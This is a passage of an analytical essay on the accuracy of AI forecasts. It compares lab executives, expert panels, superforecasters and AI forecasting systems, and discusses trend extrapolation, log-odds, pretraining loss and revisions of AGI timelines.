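| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic: models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met at a 50% success rate, not at 80% |
| OpenAI: an AI research intern | September 2026 | No clear test |
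| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Meta's coding agents | October 2026 | Probably met |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft: AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Musk: AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open, partly met |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
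| OpenAI: a full AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind: 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Open |

Insiders' forecasts were most accurate when they predicted something specific and measurable, and least accurate when they compared AI with humans in general terms. Schrittwieser's forecast didn't require inside information, because the trend in METR's published time horizons already supported it.

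Legg's is the only forecast in the table with a numerical probability, though Musk has also given one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as "100%" sure that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, which he expected by 2030. If he is wrong, the forecast will get an infinitely bad log score because he gave it a probability of 100%.

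### What outsiders expected at the time

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered its first surveys in 2025, when most of these insiders made their predictions. Murphy and colleagues note that lab leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates from 2026 to 2029, and that most of the panel rejected those dates. The panel also tended to doubt the survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030, which was the closest to what some of the leaders had described.

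Nobody can score that disagreement until 2030, but one of the panel's more measurable forecasts has already proved far too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the experts who rejected the lab leaders' dates therefore also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. This makes their rejection less persuasive, although a system can excel at mathematics and still be far below human level at most other work.

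Outsiders have since moved towards the insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 that experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has moved further, writing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he writes, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. Part of his evidence came from a three-month study METR did inside Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

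### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, "and only a little". Todd suggests that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

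A forecast by Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, fits this rule well. In July 2025 he said that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called this "pure fantasy". An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt's forecast, about two months later than he had predicted.

Todd's comparison also shows how large the outsiders' errors were. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI came within three points of that after 13 months, more than three years early, so Todd had allowed at least four times as long as AI needed. The executives' error was smaller, since by Todd's own rule developments take one to three times as long as executives predict.

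However, the rule probably makes executives look more accurate than they were. Todd can measure a delay only once a prediction has come true. Amodei's claim about all code is now 21 months old, well over three times his longest estimate, and may still be false. Leaving out such cases, or assuming that they will come true soon, makes the average delay look too short. It is also too early to test the rule on longer forecasts. A one-year prediction from December 2024 would not fall outside Todd's range until December 2027.

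The results also depend on which predictions are counted. Executives make hundreds of remarks about the future, usually without probabilities, and reviewers have to decide which ones were forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger, which logs the "loudest" predictions, has settled only five. Three came from current lab leaders (Amodei, Musk and Altman), and all three missed. The only hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of an Olympiad gold, but he had said only that the chance was at least 16%, and may well have thought it unlikely.

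Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing executives' hype. A finding that executives were nearly right helps defend him. He is open about his own errors, though, including his forecast of only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

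The most serious problem is that his groups made different kinds of forecast. Superforecasters and researchers mostly forecast test scores, mathematics and revenue, where progress was fast, while executives often predicted changes in work or AI that surpassed humans at everything. If superforecasters had been asked in March 2025 whether AI would write 90% of all code by September, most would surely have said no, and they would have been right. Executives might have done very well at forecasting FrontierMath scores. The comparison also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours the most optimistic forecasters.

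Outsiders do not always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the median respondent to AI Digest's survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025.

### What insiders knew about pretraining

Lab employees have information that outsiders lack, and a recent disclosure gives some idea of how useful it is. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text.

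Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this value over many words or parts of words. Researchers use the same log score for human forecasters, and lower is again better.

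APPSO gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing a stream of original results on open mathematics problems at around 0.76. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical chance a model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 would have taken 22 months at the old pace and takes three at the new one.

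Outsiders learned of this nine months after it began. When the expert panel forecast time horizons in April and May 2026, its median forecast implied roughly the average pace since 2019. OpenAI's researchers presumably already had loss figures showing that their newest models had broken from the old trend. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan says that labs rarely share such data and that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

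The record might have improved outsiders' forecasts in early 2026, but a year earlier it could easily have made them worse. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who relied on loss in 2025 might have concluded that progress had stalled, even though the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 41% that year.

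Most of the gains in those years came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a measure of capability.

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the acceleration. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the company's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. This explains the jump well, but gw offered the explanation after seeing the chart. It would be more convincing if outsiders had used the same facts to predict a jump of this size beforehand.

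The jump in loss may also overstate how much AI improved. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, which affects the score. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which loss doesn't measure.

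Insiders also could not tell what a model would be able to do just from knowing that its loss would fall to 0.76. Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If that is true of OpenAI's own staff, they could tell early from their private data that something was about to improve, but had little idea what.

### Reasons to name an early date

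Executives also have reasons to say things they don't quite believe. A commenter on Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, compared listening to AI executives about AGI with listening to tobacco executives about whether tobacco is safe. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money and recruit, since talented researchers want to work at the lab that gets there first and may be paid partly in its shares.

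These motives are a good reason to discount what executives say, but we can't infer from them how much to discount it. A claim can be true even when the person making it has a financial interest in it. Many employees joined AI labs because they already expected rapid progress, so they may sincerely believe forecasts that also suit investors.

Executives may also name an early date as a warning. Suppose a government must choose a year to be ready for powerful AI, and each year of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each year of being ready too soon. It should choose the year by which powerful AI has a 20% chance of having arrived. This is the quantile loss again, with unequal penalties for being early and late. An adviser who names that year is giving sensible advice, even though there is an 80% chance that the AI will arrive later. Anthropic gave its date in a set of policy recommendations,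 so it may have meant the date as this kind of warning, although it wrote that it "expected" powerful AI by then.

Targets cause similar confusion because journalists and investors often repeat them as forecasts, and executives rarely correct the mistake. A company might set a deadline it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date makes people work faster. When Altman announced the intern and researcher goals, he said OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach them.

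Another commenter on Todd's article complained that Amodei's date always seems to be two to three years away. An honest forecaster's date could also keep moving back like this. Someone who thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving each year will always have a median about two and a half years away. On that estimate, the chance of three years passing without AGI is 42%, so that would be no great surprise. The chance of ten years passing without it is about 6%, and by then the forecaster should have changed their mind.

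### Industry staff on expert panels

Forecasts that industry employees make privately can help separate the effect of inside information from the effect of incentives. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays its members for accuracy and publishes mostly group results, so an employee has little reason to exaggerate. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff, and few were statistically significant.

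The panel did not show industry members expecting much faster AI progress than other experts. With 76 industry members and 263 other experts, it could detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large gap should have shown up. This suggests that the early dates come from the people who run the labs and some of their staff, not from the industry as a whole.

The comparison provides much less evidence about frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 worked at leading AI companies, so a difference would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be detectable. Probably few of those 20 knew about unreleased models, and any who did may have kept that knowledge out of their forecasts. The comparison also shows only that the groups made similar forecasts, not which group was more accurate.

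### How to score insiders fairly

A fair test would ask insiders and outsiders for probabilities on the same questions on the same day. It would have to include dull questions as well as exciting ones, and count every answer. Executives would need to take part under their own names, separately from their employees, because theirs are the public claims people act on.

The organisers would have to avoid questions whose answers the insiders control. Zuckerberg can make his forecast about Meta's code come true by telling engineers to use AI more, and a lab can decide when to release a model or whether to report its score. Questions about a rival's models, or about tests that an outside body runs, would be better.

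Confidentiality is the hardest part of publishing forecasts by lab staff. Pachocki writes that publishing the loss record gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and honest forecasts from its staff would do the same. A lab could give the forecasts to an outside organisation that published them only after the questions resolved, when most of the secrets would be out of date.

Insiders might win a forecasting contest because they had seen better data, not because they had better judgement. Organisers could test this by showing some of the outsiders the same internal measurements before they answered. If those outsiders then did as well as the insiders, policymakers would gain more from making labs publish their data than from asking executives when they expect new capabilities to arrive.

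## Why do forecasters miss, and what makes forecasts better?

Most of the benchmark forecasts that people have scored were too low. Some of this could be bad luck, since benchmarks tend to rise together, but shared habits of reasoning probably explain more of it. Todd found two such habits in his own forecasts. He had averaged an old trend with a new one and misread percentages.

### Choosing between two trends

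AI progress sped up around 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between what the old and new paces implied, but progress continued at the faster pace.

Small differences in pace add up quickly. If a model's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every d months, it will be 2^(12/d) hours after a year. METR's horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The four months below is an illustration, slightly slower than the recent pace:

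| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| Halfway between (5.1 months) | 5.1 hours | 26 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |

If the faster trend holds, the halfway forecast is 36% too low after one year and 59% too low after two.

Averaging the two trends was reasonable in early 2025, but a single number in the middle doesn't show which outcomes the forecaster thinks are likely. Someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely should expect a result near 3.3 hours or near 8, and would be a little surprised by 5.

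The old trend of doubling every seven months is harder to defend in 2026, but the expert panel's spring forecast for the 80% horizon still roughly followed it. Todd forecast 6 hours by December, which is what doubling every four months from April's 1.5 hours would give. The choice of trend is enough to explain the whole gap between his forecast and the panel's.

### Reading percentages on a straight line

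A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress plots as a curve. The plot is often closer to a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and equal steps in log-odds multiply that ratio by the same amount.

Suppose a model starts at 2% and its ratio of successes to failures quadruples every six months:

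| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | |
| 6 | −2.5 | 8% | 6 points |
| 12 | −1.1 | 25% | 17 points |
| 18 | 0.3 | 57% | 32 points |
| 24 | 1.7 | 84% | 27 points |
| 30 | 3.0 | 95% | 12 points |
| 36 | 4.4 | 99% | 3 points |

The pace never changes, but progress looks slow, then very fast, then slow again. A straight line through the first two scores would give a forecast of 24% for month 24, when the score is 84%. A line through the scores for months 12 and 18 would give a forecast of 121% for month 30.

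Todd's example is that moving from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as moving from 10% to 20%. This is roughly right in log-odds, where the steps are 0.71 and 0.81. Moving from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20.

For FrontierMath, the starting point of the trend mattered more than the scale used to extend it. The best score rose from 2% to about 41% over 2025. Extending that rise for nine months gives 70% on a straight line and 91% in log-odds. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, so log-odds came much closer. But if the trend starts from the 18.7% that Epoch AI measured for o3 instead of 2%, the two methods give 57% and 61%, both far too low.

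There isn't much evidence that other forecasters made this mistake. Some of AI Digest's respondents said that scores climb quickly in the middle of the range. By Epoch AI's figures, progress on OSWorld was about 1.4 times as fast as expected on either scale. Misreading percentages can't explain that error, though it may explain why people expected so little from benchmarks where AI was still near zero.

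### Starting from old facts

The clearest case of an outdated starting point comes from biosecurity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The test is hard enough that virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

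Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The model scored 43.8% on the full test.

Experts who were off by five years about something that happened within months had probably misjudged the present more than the future. The institute concluded that they were underestimating current models. Their mistake is partly excusable because nobody could look up the answer. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the research paper on the study, the researchers measured how the models compared with top virologists only after seeing how much the experts thought it mattered.

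The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team. A government that trusted the 2030 date would have spent years planning for a 0.3% risk when the experts' own reasoning implied 1.5%.

### Expecting little change

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, where it is usually safe to predict that nothing dramatic will happen. On Metaculus, about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve to no. In its standard instructions, reproduced in *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

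This advice is easy to misapply to AI. If a benchmark score has risen every year, the status quo is another rise. A forecaster who takes the status quo to mean this year's score will predict too low a score nearly every time.

The habit may explain why superforecasters were further off than domain experts in the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't fit their more recent forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the median expert did, and nine years sooner than the public. Superforecasters may have learned from 2022, or the recent trend may have become too obvious to ignore.

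Their caution has also been useful. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts made beforehand:

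| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters all expected the models to help, but they made no detectable difference. The actual percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as most forecasters predicted. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work, whereas the biosecurity experts in the earlier study had underestimated how well it could do on a test.

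The virologists did worst. They mainly overestimated how well novices would do without any AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. Greater enthusiasm about AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since their median forecasts for novices with and without AI differ by 10 points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters.

### Which remedies work?

Good evidence supports using **trend baselines**. After months of debate, individual participants in the 2022 tournament still couldn't beat a forecast that continued the existing trend. But a forecaster has to choose which trend to continue, so it would be sensible for surveys to show at least two, one for the long run and one for the past year. It would also be sensible to show log-odds alongside percentages.

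Extrapolating from trend graphs works better for technology than for its consequences. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks the people with the best records on AI capabilities largely earned them by believing graphs whose implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that turn into agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not.

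Pooling forecasts reliably removes individual errors but not shared ones. The expert panel's median forecast for FrontierMath drew on hundreds of people and was still far too low. Choosing forecasters by their performance on other questions matters more than how many are pooled. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse.

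**Current data** greatly improves forecasts, at least those made by machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, describes an AI forecaster whose Brier score became 3.6 times as bad when its makers removed its search tool. It also cites a study in which models' performance on true-or-false forecasting questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. The evidence for people is less direct. AI Digest's outdated revenue figure probably caused a good part of the error on that question, but a proper test would give current figures to a random half of a panel of forecasters.

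New data can also make forecasts converge. After the laboratory trial, forecasters saw the results and each other's answers, then predicted the success rate in a 2026 repeat with newer models. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5%. That range is only slightly wider than the 1.3 points that one extra success would add in a group of 77.

**Wider intervals** are easy to justify on a panel that disagrees as much as this one. The typical expert's range covers only that person's uncertainty, and Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts adds about as much variance again. A range for the whole panel should therefore be about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as the typical expert's. For anything that grows exponentially, the range should also widen quickly with time. In the doubling-time example, the fast trend is 2.4 times the slow one after a year and 5.9 times after two.

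A wider range expresses more uncertainty, but it doesn't correct a forecast that is too low. Forecasters with a long record can also adjust new forecasts for their past errors. When Metaculus adjusted AI systems' probabilities this way, the Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, a small gain. Few people have enough resolved forecasts about AI to estimate their own correction.

**Mixing subject knowledge with forecasting skill** has the weakest direct evidence of these remedies. Domain experts did better on AI benchmarks in 2022, and superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, although the differences in the trial were not statistically significant. It's hard to know in advance which group will be right, so including both is an easy way to reduce the risk of relying on the wrong one. But having the groups discuss their forecasts may not help much, because the tournament's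 superforecasters barely changed theirs after hearing from experts.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast too, and they don't need months to do it. On ForecastBench, they answer dataset questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions, which come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. On market questions, the system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

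"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were about 0.15, meaning that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would fall at least that far behind by chance about 15% of the time. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so chance would produce a gap as large as Cassi's much more often, about 41% of the time.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also correctly points out that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas in practice they work in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

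Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the current market price, and forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying makes success on market questions less impressive, but it can't explain the results on dataset questions, where AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters by May.

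Metaculus compares professionals and AI systems more cleanly because both answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals can read and discuss each other's forecasts. The score works like Metaculus's Peer score but compares only the two teams. A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the AI team typically gave the outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | AI team's average score | Professionals' lead significant? |
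|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The lead hasn't been statistically significant in 2026, and by summer it was almost gone. The spring result had a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so it could easily have missed a small real advantage for either side. The best individual humans are still ahead, and professionals took the first four places in the summer ranking.

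AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. One came third in the spring round, and in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer round, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build such systems, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

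### How soon did people expect this?

In a survey published in February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2033. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger had come closer in October 2025 by extrapolating the improvement in scores. Their paper, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement of parity came four months before their central date.

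The gap was closing far faster than most of the panel expected, though the panel's dates aren't strictly wrong yet, since parity is not a clear win.

The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the post left out a passage from the full report in which many forecasters doubted that the milestone would mean much. They cited the old human baseline, the many data-heavy questions, and the number of AI systems entered, one of which might pass by luck.

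This is a fair objection to the word "bullish", because someone can expect AI to pass a test early because the test is easy. But it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. The superforecasters who thought the design favoured AI had an extra reason to name an early date, and the median was still 2028. Good Judgment also noted at the time that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions, but within five months an AI system ranked above them.

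### Can AI forecast AI?

Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can predict AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem before the end of the year, but OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

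A system could do very well on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus contests, which cover elections, prices, sport and much else, and still forecast AI very badly. It may be at a particular disadvantage on AI because its training data ends before the newest models come out, so unless it searches well, its picture of AI is out of date. If it is also instructed to favour the status quo, it has two of the weaknesses that seem to have misled human forecasters.

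The organisers of a survey like AI Digest's could easily test this. Each January, they could collect quantile forecasts from AI systems on the survey's benchmarks, and a year later compare them with the human median and with trend lines chosen in advance. The AI forecasts would be useful if they beat the human median, but beating the trend lines would be much better evidence that the systems understood something about where AI was going.

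## Does short-range accuracy make long-range forecasts credible?

There is little evidence so far that people who forecast next year's benchmark scores well also make good forecasts about 2040 or 2100. After the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

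This means that neither the people who feared a catastrophe nor the people who dismissed one can point to a better record. It doesn't mean that accuracy is irrelevant, because the test could easily have missed a real link. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill poorly, and luck pulls the correlation towards zero:

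observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

If the true correlation were 0.3 and a fifth of the variation came from skill, the organisers would expect to observe only about 0.13.

The groups in the tournament also differed little in accuracy, which may be why accuracy predicted little here. Similarly, height barely predicts success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

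The result is even harder to apply to AI because the questions covered a mix of subjects. Forecasting hydrogen prices well is almost no evidence that someone understands machine learning. The domain experts did better on the AI questions and were also more inclined to believe that AGI might exist by 2030, but that is a single comparison between two groups.

Even a much larger tournament would have trouble distinguishing between forecasters who expect the same near future. An outcome helps us choose between two forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance to an AI winning gold at the Olympiad, and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted their views of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. If both had said 8%, the gold medal would have given us no reason to favour either view, however much they disagreed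 about 2100.

### Agreeing on the scores but not on what they mean

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later.

The people with longer timelines gave lower forecasts on average, but Epoch AI points out that someone can have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people. Epoch AI describes this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. RE-Bench, for example, has self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

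The AI Futures Project's own forecasts depend heavily on this kind of judgement. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To forecast when this milestone will arrive from METR's time horizons, you need to estimate how fast the horizon is growing and how long it has to be. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon in April 2026 from three years of human work to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

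If time horizons double every four months, they take about six months to grow from one year to three, and more than two years to grow from one year to a hundred. Forecasters who disagree about which of these three horizons AI needs to replace programmers could therefore agree on every time horizon METR will publish in 2027 and still differ by years on when the replacement will happen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which avoids this problem but relies partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

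Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short-range, well-specified questions may be badly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed.

### What changes of mind can tell us

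Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but we can look at how forecasters revise it. A good forecaster should expect their revisions to average zero. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next month already has a reason to raise it today.

Suppose you give AI a 30% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030, and you are waiting for a report that will either raise your forecast to 60% or lower it to 20%. You must think there is a 25% chance that the report will raise it, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If you thought both results were equally likely, your forecast today should be 40%.

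In this example your forecast will probably fall, but the possible rise is three times as large as the possible fall, so the average change is zero. A run of small moves in one direction can therefore be sensible. For example, the forecast probability of a breakthrough by a fixed deadline should fall a little each month that passes without one. The median forecast date tends to move later while nothing happens. A long series of moves towards earlier dates is more suspicious, because it requires a long series of surprises.

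The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has revised one long-range forecast so far. Its members use a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, an American forecaster, to rate how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people about nine months later:

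| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' revision is almost exactly the size we would expect if news about AI's impact arrived evenly until the end of 2040. Their combined forecast has a standard deviation of roughly one level, and about 5% of the news would arrive in nine months, so the typical revision would be √0.05, or about 0.2 of a level. The superforecasters' revision is nearly twice that, which is unusual but could easily happen by chance.

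Most participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but about 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The superforecasters closed about half of the gap between themselves and the experts. If they regularly move towards the experts on questions about AI, they should do so sooner, but one revision is too little evidence of a pattern.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have much longer records. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects their median dates for AGI, some of which they had to reconstruct from old comments:

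| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. They moved them slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November.

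We should hope to see forecasts move both earlier and later, though newspapers reported the 2025 revisions as a retreat from *AI 2027*. The problem is that these forecasts rarely change direction. Including some changes that the table leaves out, Kokotajlo's median has moved 11 times: four times earlier, four times later, and then three times earlier. If each direction were a coin toss, 11 moves would include two or fewer reversals only about one time in 18. Lifland's forecast moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total.

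This suggests that both men adjusted only part of the way each time they saw new evidence. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the two share evidence and models, the definition of AGI varied, and some of the changes are small enough to be rounding. However, Lifland gives a likely cause for his own series of changes. In 2021 he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought the AI field attracted people who believed in them, and in July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU.

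Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates one of the more reliable signals in AI forecasting, and a forecast of a specific year one of the less reliable. The shift is good evidence that the old forecasts were wrong, but a poor reason to move a current forecast earlier, because a good forecaster has already accounted for whatever caused it. Extrapolating the shift makes sense only if you think forecasters are still reacting too slowly.

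### The move to 2027

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Roughly, AI reaches this level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

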